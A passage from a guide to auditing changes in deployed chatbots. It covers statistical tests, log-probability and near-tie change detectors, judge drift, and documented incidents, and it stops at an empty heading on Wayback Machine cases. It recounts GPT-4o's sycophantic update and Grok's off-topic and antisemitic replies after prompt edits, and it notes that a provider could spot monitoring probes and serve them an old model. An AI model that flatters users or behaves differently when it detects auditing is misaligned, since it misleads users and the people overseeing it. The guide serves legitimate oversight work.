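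The uncorrected tests are more useful as a screen. Suppose 30 of the 2,000 comparisons between weeks 20 and 21 fall below 0.05. The collector asks those 30 questions another 100 times each and compares the new answers with the 100 from weeks 15 to 19, which played no part in the screen. With only 30 tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017. A rise from 10 refusals in 100 to 30 in 100 would pass. This adds only 3,000 requests to the weekly 40,000, but the new answers show only how the system behaves when the collector sends the requests. A change that lasted three days may have gone by then.

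### Pooling related questions

Many real changes affect a whole subject. If a provider tightens its policy on elections, refusals may rise a little on every voting question, but not enough to stand out on any one of them. Pooling the answers across questions makes such a change much easier to find.

Suppose the collector sorts the panel into 20 groups of 20 questions, so each group gets 400 answers a week from each system. Refusals in the group of questions about voting double from 40 to 80. For a single question, a doubling from 2 to 4 out of 20 has a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of a change. For the whole group, the p-value is about 0.0001. With 20 groups and five systems there are 100 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005 and the group's increase is statistically significant.

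Pooling can also hide a change. If one voting question goes from 2 refusals to 18 and the other 19 questions stay the same, the group's total goes from 40 to 56, with a p-value of about 0.1. The change in that one question, tested alone, would be significant even at the strictest threshold above. It makes sense to run both pooled and single-question tests and divide the 5% between them. The groups must be in the published plan, because a collector who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find one in which refusals rose.

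Dima and colleagues also use Fisher's method, which combines p-values instead of counts. For *k* independent tests it computes

Ψ = −2 (ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + … + ln *P*ₖ)

and compares the result with a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.08, none of them significant, combine to about 0.02. This is handy when the questions have different kinds of scores. But ordinary two-sided p-values carry no direction, so a rise on one question and a fall on another would count together as evidence of change.

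All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. They may not be, because answers from the same afternoon share servers, and a two-hour fault can affect dozens of them. A cautious collector can shuffle whole days instead of single answers. There are 3,432 ways to divide two weeks into two groups of seven days. If every day in June had more refusals than every day in May, only 2 of those divisions would be as extreme, giving a p-value of about 0.0006. That would convince most people about a single planned comparison, but it narrowly misses the threshold for 100 tests. A third or fourth week of data solves this.

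### Watching week after week

A collector who compares each new week's outputs with May's, and stops at the first significant result, risks a false alarm every week. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is far above 5%. Methods for continuous monitoring account for this.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains a family of methods that trelat evidence of change as winnings in a betting game. Suppose long records show that a chatbot refuses a certain question 10% of the time. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the rate has risen to 30%. Each refusal multiplies the money by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 / 0.9) = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning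 $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the bettor plays. The collector can therefore check the balance after every answer and declare a change when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the archive. Statisticians call the balance an e-value.

Starting with $1, the bettor has about 10 cents after a week with 2 refusals in 20 answers, and about $1,240 after a week with 9. With 2,000 bettors, one for each pair of question and system, the threshold rises to 2,000 × $20 = $40,000. If the refusal rate really is 45%, a bettor will typically reach $40,000 in about 30 answers, or a week and a half. This is a big improvement on waiting for a week with 16 refusals, but part of the improvement comes from treating the 10% starting rate as known. If the true rate had been 15% all along, the game would favour the bettor even though nothing had changed, and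 the 5% guarantee would fail. The collector should estimate the starting rate from months of answers, though even 500 answers leave a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

The bettor also loses almost everything during quiet months, so a later change takes longer to show up. Change-point detection deals with this by topping the balance up to $1 whenever it falls below that. This weakens the guarantee, because any system watched for long enough will eventually set off a false alarm. With a threshold of $40,000, each bettor will on average go at least 40,000 answers between false alarms. The whole panel produces 40,000 answers a week, so the collector should expect no more than about one false alarm a week. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and lists refusal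 behaviour among the things worth monitoring this way.

Richter and colleagues' own test doesn't need a known starting rate. It gives the same prompt to the old model and the new one and scores both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, then places the bet. The balance is multiplied by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

where φ is the network's output, always between −½ and ½, and ε is a tolerance. Setting ε above zero lets the collector ignore differences too small to matter. The researchers tried the test on three open-weight models whose safety training they had gradually removed. With up to 2,000 prompts it caught nearly 80% of even the mildest alterations to Llama 3, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Saved answers could stand in for the old model after a provider retires it. The test isn't designed to find a narrow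 change such as a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply e-values to live services. Their system sends 800 very short requests, compares the answers with an earlier set, and accumulates the evidence from round to round. They tested it by secretly changing a model on their own server. It detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and a lower-precision copy in the next round. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds, so a single comparison would probably have missed it. They also monitored one open-weight model at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never set off an alarm, while DeepInfra's did in nearly every round. A collector can't say much about when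 an endpoint like DeepInfra's changed, because its behaviour isn't steady to begin with.

### Tracking log probabilities

Full rounds are expensive to run every hour. Two newer methods detect small changes in a model from a single token of output, for a few dollars a year or less.

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities that some APIs return alongside each token. Suppose a model's first token is "No" with probability 60% one week and 54% the next. To find that difference by counting answers, a collector would need very roughly 1,000 answers from each week. If the API reports the probabilities, a few requests are enough. APIs report them as logarithms, in this case about −0.51 and −0.62. These numbers wobble a little from request to request because of rounding, so the method compares averages:

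1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this *N* times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from a response's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. For each of the *n* tokens that appeared, compute its average log probability in the first period, *a*ᵢ, and in the second, *b*ᵢ.
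4. Compute the average gap, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
5. Shuffle all 2*N* responses, split them into two random groups and compute *S* again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

Step 5 is a permutation test. If "No" has log probabilities of −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in the first period and −0.60, −0.61 and −0.62 in the second, *S* is 0.10. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into two groups of three, and only two of them give a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.1. With ten responses from each period there are 184,756 splits, and if the two periods' values again don't overlap, the p-value is about 0.00001.

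The researchers tested log probability tracking on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They compared it with two other methods, one based on 100 algebra questions and the other on 50-token answers to 25 prompts. They measured the chance that each method would give a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Log probability tracking reached 91.5%, the algebra questions 87.8% and the 50-token answers 67.0%. The margins of error for the first two overlap, but log probability tracking was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. For example, it could reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could reliably detect a removal only when it reached about a sixteenth.

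At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year for log probability tracking, $146 for the longer answers and $332 for the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so a proper comparison takes several hours of sampling.

In the live study of 189 endpoints, the researchers compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. In more than four months, this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, or how many smaller changes went undetected.

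The main limitation is that many APIs don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from dozens of providers, only 23% of the working endpoints did.

### Watching near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by examining only the token itself. Their method, B3IT, relies on prompts for which two tokens tie as the model's most likely first token.

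At temperature zero, a model picks the token with the highest score. If "No" scores 5.00 and "Yes" scores 4.00, a slight change to the model might raise "Yes" to 4.01, and the output stays the same. But if both score 5.00, rounding noise decides between them, and the model gives each about half the time. The same slight change would then raise "Yes" to 5.01, and the model would stop answering "No". Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, prompts with a tie, which they call border inputs, become ever more sensitive to small changes in the model, while prompts without one become useless for detecting them.

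Exact ties ought to be very rare, but limited precision makes them fairly common, so the search is simple:

1. Send a large number of random one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each.
2. Keep up to five that produced more than one first token.
3. Send each of these 50 times and record how often each token appears.
4. At every later check, send each one three times and compare.

The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If "Yes" and "No" each had a 50% share and now only "Yes" appears, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. With only three samples, an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time, so the method averages the distance over the five prompts. In the live study, the researchers counted a change only if the average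 stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

In tests on altered open-weight models, B3IT scored about 90% on the same measure as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only the output scored 88% and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One of these matched an entry in a provider's public list of changes.

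A wider search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed on two because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer and therefore contains the first token. Collectors will often face this problem with current reasoning models. Border inputs are also specific to one model, so collectors may have to search for new ones after a change.

### From an alarm to a fuller round

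Neither detector shows what changed. At one of the 189 endpoints, the probabilities stayed the same but were attached to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens. No voter would have noticed this change, but an alarm of the same size could also mean that the provider had installed a different model.

Even tests that use more of the output differ in what they count as a change. *AgentProv* (2026) compares nine live endpoints with reference copies of the models they are supposed to serve. Its own test, based on the actions a model chooses when it has tools, accepted seven of the nine as genuine. Two other tests, based on the text, accepted one and two endpoints respectively, probably because hidden prompts and formatting changed the wording much more than the choice of actions. In a dispute about voting advice, neither kind of test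 would directly show whether the advice had changed.

The detectors work best as alarms. In the running example, a program could probe each of the five systems every hour for a few dollars a year. When an alarm goes off, the collector runs the whole panel on that system within a day, 8,000 questions in all, and compares the answers with the last weekly round to see what changed. The hourly probes date the change, often to within a day. A collector who searches a year of weekly refusal rates for the largest jump is in effect running about 50 tests and must correct for them, but needs only one test if the alarm has already fixed the date.

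The collector should keep the extra rounds separate from the weekly series, since they were run because something looked odd. The weekly rounds also have to continue when there is no alarm, because the alarm can miss changes. A provider can change a filter that acts on finished answers, or make answers shorter, without affecting the first token. It could also recognise a customer who sends "x" every hour and keep serving that customer the old model.

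### Scoring the answers

Every test of refusals or errors depends on counting them correctly. Each of the three common counting methods can make behaviour seem to have changed when it hasn't.

Keyword rules take little effort to apply, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result, but they fail when the chatbot changes its phrasing. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 sensitive questions that it wasn't supposed to answer. In March 2023 it tended to refuse with a paragraph of explanation, and in June with a short apology. A rule built around the phrases in the March refusals could easily have missed the June ones, making it seem that GPT-4 was refusing less often. The researchers labelled every response by hand and found that it was refusing more often, with direct answers falling from 21% of the questions in March to 5% in June.

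Human coders can recognise a refusal in any wording, but they get tired, disagree with each other and can be swayed by their expectations. They should see the answers in random order without dates, so that someone who believes the chatbot got worse can't mark June's answers more harshly. Two people should score a shared sample. Simple agreement can be misleading when refusals are rare. If each coder marks 10% of answers as refusals, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. The usual cause of low agreement is an unclear rule, such as one that doesn't say whether sending the voter to an official website counts as a refusal.

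An AI model, known as a judge, will do most of the scoring, and an update can change its error rates. Suppose a chatbot's true refusal rate stays at 10%. The old judge recognises 80% of refusals and wrongly marks 1% of other answers as refusals, so it reports a rate of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 1% = 8.9%. A new judge recognises 95% but wrongly marks 4%, so it reports 13.1%. On one system's 8,000 weekly answers, the count rises from 712 to 1,048. Every test described above would show a significant change, even after a correction for 2,000 tests, although the chatbot's behaviour is the same.

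The new judge is better at recognising refusals, so the collector shouldn't necessarily go back to the old one. The collector should have the new judge rescore the old answers, and compare only scores from the same judge. A correction estimated from a rescored sample may not fit other subjects or systems, so any period in a published comparison needs full rescoring. Rescoring is needed less often with an open-weight judge on the collector's own computer, because nobody else can update it.

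Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate if the chatbot adopts a style that the judge scores inaccurately. Researchers can usually detect this by having people who don't know the dates score a few hundred answers from each period, then comparing their scores with the judge's.

### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

Several of these problems affected the best-known claim that a chatbot had got worse. In the summer of 2023, many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. Then, in July, Chen and colleagues reported in the original abstract of their paper that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof.

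The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On their evidence, GPT-4 had switched from one bad guess to another, and only the first was correct for the numbers in the original test.

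They had a similar complaint about the programming test. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only and counted an answer as a success if it ran without edits. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made it fail. In a later version of the study, the researchers reported the results both ways. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% with the marks left in, but rose from 52% to 70% with them removed. The rise is uncertain because there were only 50 problems, and Fisher's test on 26 and 35 successes gives a p-value of about 0.1. The formatting was still a real change, and it would have broken any software that ran the code automatically.

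The later version also balanced the number test with 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to the 50% it would score by answering "composite" every time. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found both versions of GPT-4 equally bad. The most likely explanation is that Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. That removed about 95% of the composites in the range. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, and report that the March version correctly identified numbers divisible by 2 or 5. So GPT-4 probably did get worse at telling primes from typical composites, though by much less than the first headline suggested.

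This doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's abilities from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, and they expect the behaviour to vary much more as companies adjust their models. The June version had stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. They also doubted that the March version had been doing the arithmetic. One of its answers listed every factor it needed to check for 19,997, then stated, without showing any division, that none of them worked.

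They could quote that answer because Chen and colleagues had published all their prompts and responses. With only the percentages, a critic might have guessed that formatting was the problem but couldn't have shown it, and nobody could have rescored the code. But the saved answers included no tests of composite numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor had to ask new questions, which they could do only because OpenAI still offered both versions. A collector can't count on old versions staying available. If the right answer to every eligibility question on the panel is "yes, you can vote", a chatbot that starts saying yes to everyone will appear to improve, and once the old version is gone, nobody will be able to ask it about people who can't vote.

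## Tracing a change to its cause and to a commitment

Suppose the tests leave little doubt that system B answered voting questions differently in June than in May. The change alone gives the voter no case against anyone, because companies update their models all the time, most updates break no promise, and the cause may lie outside the company. To make a complaint, she has to name the promise, rule or duty that the change breached, and she often has to show what caused the change.

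### What each cause tends to look like

The one-token detectors can't identify the cause of a change. Full rounds give more clues, since different causes tend to affect different questions, endpoints and dates.

| Cause | Questions affected | Endpoints affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Many subjects at once, often with a new style or length | Services that use the updated name, but not dated versions | A lasting step |
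| System prompt | Whatever the new instruction touches, sometimes with one topic turning up everywhere | One product, but not the plain API | A sudden step, sometimes lasting only hours |
| Safety filter | A narrow subject, with refusals in identical words or as error codes | All models behind the same filter | A sudden step |
| Routing (which model or machine gets a request) | Sensitive questions, or a random share of all questions | Some accounts or plans but not others | Two kinds of answer in the same period |
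| Compression (storing the weights less precisely to save money) | Mostly hard questions and long answers | One provider of an open-weight model, but not its rivals | A small, lasting step |
| Infrastructure fault | A share of requests on any subject | Several models on the same machines | Irregular until the repair |
| Changed web sources | Questions that the changed pages cover | Only services with search on, possibly from several companies | Soon after the pages change |

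These are only tendencies. New weights can change a single subject, and a long system prompt can change nearly everything.

The form of a refusal can also help identify its cause. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code with a fixed message about limited access, which OpenAI's documentation didn't mention. The error probably came from software around the model. GPT-5 refused the two abortion pages in ordinary sentences about medical details, so those refusals more likely came from a change in the model or its instructions.

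### Narrowing the causes down

Suppose system B's app, with search on, gave 2 wrong answers out of 20 to the Georgia question one week and 15 the next. The collector can rule out some causes by comparing that series with others from the same days:

- If the app still answers correctly with search off, the web pages or the search tool are the likely cause.
- If the API gives the same answers as before, the cause is probably in the app, for instance its system prompt.
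- If the general model name has changed but a dated version hasn't, new weights are likely. This was the pattern when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in October 2024.
- If the weights are public and other providers' copies haven't changed, the cause is probably in B's own machines or software.
- If the baseline questions have changed too, the collector should check their own program first.

A provider's filter may also have its own endpoint. Dai and colleagues sent their Wikipedia pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flags harmful text. The endpoint didn't flag more pages about Israel when GPT-4.1 began refusing them, so a change in that filter probably didn't cause the refusals.

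Each comparison can identify a cause only if the two endpoints differ in a single respect. An app and an API usually differ in several, so an unchanged API narrows the possible causes of a change in the app without identifying which one is responsible.

### Grok's system prompts

Incidents that a company later explained are a good test of an archive. Several involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that also replies to posts on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated topics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives a baseball player's performance and a picture of a dog as examples. VentureBeat reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning.

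Even if only one reply in five had gone off topic, a collector who put 14 ordinary questions a day to the reply bot would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one that day. An API panel would probably have missed the change because, according to xAI, it was made to the prompt on X. The archive would have kept the replies, many of which X appears to have deleted, according to The Decoder. It wouldn't have caught the behaviour before the public did, since a *New York Times* reporter documented it the same day.

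The replies couldn't have shown who changed the prompt or whether that person had permission. One Grok reply attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but that reply is just another output and may have repeated xAI's explanation.

In July the reply bot praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. That is less than a tenth of a week, so a collector who ran each weekly round in one sitting would have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Even questions asked during those hours might not have triggered the behavior if each one started a fresh conversation, because xAI said the instructions made Grok echo the views already in a thread.

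xAI found the instructions responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt to see which ones matter. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Outsiders can't run that experiment without the exact prompt.

Grok also had a problem with web sources that month. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Asking the same question with search off would have helped identify this cause. xAI responded by editing the prompt, so a collector who looked only at when the answers improved might have blamed the old prompt alone.

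### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

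At 100 answers a week from each app, the archive in the running example would hold about 43 ChatGPT answers from 25 to 27 April. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 40%, those three days would have been enough to detect the change. But the questions have to be ones that a model could answer with flattery, and a question about Georgia's primary hardly is. OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

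It would have been hard to use the archive to separate the effects of the new prompt from those of the return to the old model, because the two changes came about a day apart. It would have been impossible to use it to find the cause within the training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

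### Faults that affect some requests

Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes two bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse. The first affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a growing effect from 29 August. The second ran from 26 August to 5 September and affected Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and, as Anthropic added later, Opus 3. Chauvin and colleagues, citing Anthropic's later technical account, report that the problems affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

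Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 6% of the panel wrong, and half of the degraded answers are wrong. Of 8,000 answers a week, 480 would normally be wrong.

| Share of the week's requests degraded | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 480 |
| 1% | 515 |
| 4% | 621 |
| 16% | 1,043 |

The difference between 480 and 515 is well within ordinary variation, so the archive could easily have missed the bug for most of August. It would probably have detected a rise to 4%. By then Anthropic was about to open its own investigation, so the archive might have revealed the bug a few days earlier at most.

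Records from several models would have been more useful for separating the two bugs, because a decline in Haiku 3.5 from 26 August couldn't have come from the bug that affected only Sonnet 4. But the answers couldn't have shown whether the decline was accidental, since a bug and a deliberate attempt to save money can produce the same bad answers.

### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

The best-documented case from 2026 is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

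- **4 March to 7 April:** Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, which made answers faster but slightly less intelligent.
- **26 March to 10 April:** a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- **16 to 20 April:** a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its text short, which made its code worse.

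None of this affected the API. A collector with only an API panel would have seen no decline and would have had good reason to suspect the tool instead of the model.

Claude Code sends its effort setting to the API with each request, so a collector who saved that traffic could have seen "medium" replace "high" on 4 March without judging any answers. A panel that starts a new conversation for every question would have missed the deletion bug, because those sessions are never idle for an hour.

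The prompt line would have been very hard to detect from answers. In one of Anthropic's tests, it lowered performance by 3%. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, a collector would need about 2,900 answers from before the change and 2,900 from after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The second set would have had to be collected within the four days the line was in use.

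Anthropic also had trouble finding causes. Its staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the deletion bug took over a week to find. It identified the prompt line by ablation, as xAI had done. An outsider who has only the model's answers shouldn't claim to know the exact cause when the company that wrote the software needed weeks to find it.

### A model swap in a changelog

Chauvin and colleagues matched only one change to a public changelog, that of Together AI, a company that serves open-weight models. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model.

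The researchers' daily checks could detect the swap within a day or so and confirm it after four days, but they couldn't have identified the new model. Its name was in the changelog, which also undermines any complaint that Together AI made the swap secretly. A customer could still object to getting one model under another's name.

Two other detected changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI's changelog for 23 January lists a redirect from that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have done the same. Their suggestion is a good reason to ask both companies, but one company's changelog is poor evidence of what another did.

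### What providers answer when asked

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that in June and July 2025, some of the providers whose endpoints seemed to have changed were asked whether a change had occurred and what it was. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Companies' replies are worth keeping. Nebius, for example, would find it hard to argue after its answer that its endpoints never change. Silence isn't an admission, because a company may have security or commercial reasons for not describing its systems.

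A provider will find it harder to avoid a narrow question than a broad one such as "Did anything change in May?" The collector can ask whether the weights behind one model name changed between two stated times, and include the identifiers of a few requests made before and after the suspected change. The provider can answer yes or no without revealing how its system works. The collector should save the question, the date and any reply, and anchor them like other records.

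Sometimes an error message shows what caused a change. The same researchers' hourly requests for one token from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to fail between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025. According to the error message, the minimum was now 16 tokens.

### An archive of what companies said

To connect a change to a promise, the collector also needs an archive of the companies' own statements. It should include changelogs, release notes, status pages, published system prompts, behaviour policies, model documentation, and public promises by each company and its senior staff. A program can save these pages every day and hash and anchor them the same way as the answers. A few dozen pages per provider add little to 40,000 records a week.

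Daily copies matter because companies revise and delete what they publish. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote on X that the company doesn't protect its system prompts because users should be able to see them. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the post has since disappeared but survives in a screenshot. Companies also add detail to their explanations over time. Anthropic's incident report said that the first bug had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be true of the month as a whole, but a reader who saved only that page would not know about the 16% peak.

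The archive should also distinguish the date of a statement from the date the collector saved it. If Monday's copy of a policy differs from Tuesday's, the collector can say only that the company changed it between the two saves, unless the page gives the time of the change.

A published system prompt is evidence of what a company said it was using, but it doesn't prove what the company actually used. After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps each file's history. But Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July incident, wasn't in that history. xAI was updating the files by hand. An outsider who compared the published versions would have wrongly concluded that Grok had never had this instruction.

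Even an accurate copy of the prompt may not explain a change. Grok used to name Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, but The Decoder reports that it no longer did so in tests from April 2025. xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control, but Grok also draws on current posts on X, so its sources could have changed instead.

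### What kind of promise it is

The wording of a promise determines how much the collector has to prove. A promise about a model's answers is the easiest to test, because the collector can compare the answers with the promise without having to show what caused them.

It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to announce changes. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not". Four months later, GPT-5's refusals about abortion rose, and Dai and colleagues found no announcement of a policy change. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because they measured the API and the promise concerned ChatGPT. The rise may also have come from something other than a model update. To show a breach, the collector would need evidence of the same rise in ChatGPT, evidence of an update, and complete copies of the release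 notes for those weeks.

Promises about intentions are the hardest to check. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades model quality "as a result of demand or other factors", and it said much the same in its account of the Claude Code problems. Yet it had deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. A critic could call that intentional degradation. Anthropic could reply that the model was the same, it had told users about the new default, and they could switch back. No one can tell from saved answers whether "model quality" includes a default setting.

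Some documents state aims without guaranteeing them. OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages the behaviour seen in the April update. Its earlier post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also refers to the Spec's principles of honesty and transparency. A reporter can fairly write that the model fell short of the company's own standard, but whether users have any right to that standard is a separate legal question.

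### A promise and six weeks of answers

The voter's dispute can show how the two archives fit together. Suppose provider B states on its chatbot's help page, "When people ask whether they can vote, we direct them to their state's official election website." The collector has saved that page every day since March. Each week the collector also submits 20 voting questions, each five times to the app and 20 times to the API. The figures below are invented.

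| Week of 2026 | App answers with the official link, out of 100 | API answers with it, out of 400 | Wording on the help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 96 | 31 | "we direct them" |
| 19 | 98 | 28 | "we direct them" |
| 20 | 69 | 33 | "we direct them" |
| 21 | 58 | 30 | "we direct them" until 22 May, then "we may direct them" |
| 22 | 60 | 29 | "we may direct them" |
| 23 | 95 | 32 | "we may direct them" |

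The daily records show that the fall began on 13 May. From then until 22 May, whatever the cause, the app often failed to do what the help page said it would. The company may reply that "we direct them" describes a general practice, since a few answers lacked the link even in good weeks. But 96 to 98 answers out of 100 with the link is a reasonable measure of that practice, and 58 is far below it.

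The API figures barely moved, so the company probably hadn't changed the underlying model. It may have removed an instruction from the app's system prompt, but a fault in the app or a change in routing could have had the same effect.

The order of events fits two explanations. The company may have dropped the links on purpose and then rewritten the page to hide it, or the links may have disappeared through an accidental fault and an employee then corrected a page that was no longer accurate. The records give a reporter grounds to ask the company about the edit, but not to accuse it of hiding a deliberate change.

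The example also shows why the second archive has to start early. Someone who first looked at the help page in June would find "we may direct them", and 58 links out of 100 wouldn't contradict it.

### When the dates match

Companies will often object, correctly, that two things happening at the same time doesn't mean that one caused the other. Matching dates can be even weaker evidence than they look. Dai and colleagues followed 52 categories in five series, which gives 260 lines on a chart. Some will rise in any given month, and there is nearly always news about abortion, Israel or policing to match with a rise. If a subject is in the news one week in four, a quarter of random rises will seem to have a political explanation.

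A detected change can also match the date of a changelog entry by chance. Suppose a detector finds eight changes in 23 days, and a provider's changelog has entries on five of those days. If the changes fell at random, the chance that at least one would share a date with an entry is 1 − (18/23)⁸, or about 86%. Together AI's entry is convincing because it also names the affected model and describes a replacement that would change the answers.

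A reversal is stronger evidence than a single match. Suppose a system's answers shift noticeably on one day in 50. The chance that they would, by coincidence, shift on the day of an update and then shift back on the day the company withdrew it is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/2, or one in 5,000. This assumes that the shifts are independent and that the dates come from the company, not from a search through the data for the best fit. Endpoints that did not shift strengthen the case, because an outside event would probably have affected them too.

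When a company publishes its prompts and offers the same model through an API, the collector can run an experiment as well as compare dates. They ask the model the panel's questions with the old prompt and with the new one, 20 times per question, in random order on the same day. If the links to official websites disappear only with the new prompt, that prompt is enough to cause the change. The company can still deny that it used the new prompt in the app on 13 May, and only its own deployment records could settle whether it did.

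## Using the record before courts and regulators

Suppose the voter sues provider B in a US federal court and offers two exhibits from the archive. One is the Georgia record of 12 May, in which system B answered that only voters registered with a party can take part in the state's primary. The other is a summary showing that system B answered this question wrongly 14 times out of 20 in week 20 and 3 times out of 20 in week 24 (the June figure, for week 24, is invented for this example).

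Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, both exhibits must be relevant and authentic, and neither can be inadmissible hearsay. Anything that amounts to expert opinion must also be reliable. The company's lawyer will probably argue mainly that the record is inauthentic and the summary is unreliable.

### Relevance

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Both exhibits should qualify. The company can point out that the collector used the API while the voter used the website, but this difference mostly affects how much the exhibits prove.

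Rule 403 is a bigger danger. It allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if, for instance, the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The single record is fairly safe if the voter offers it to show that system B could give this answer. If she offers it to show that system B usually did, the company can object that the jury needs to know about the other 19 times the question was asked, which the summary already accounts for.

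### The Wayback Machine cases

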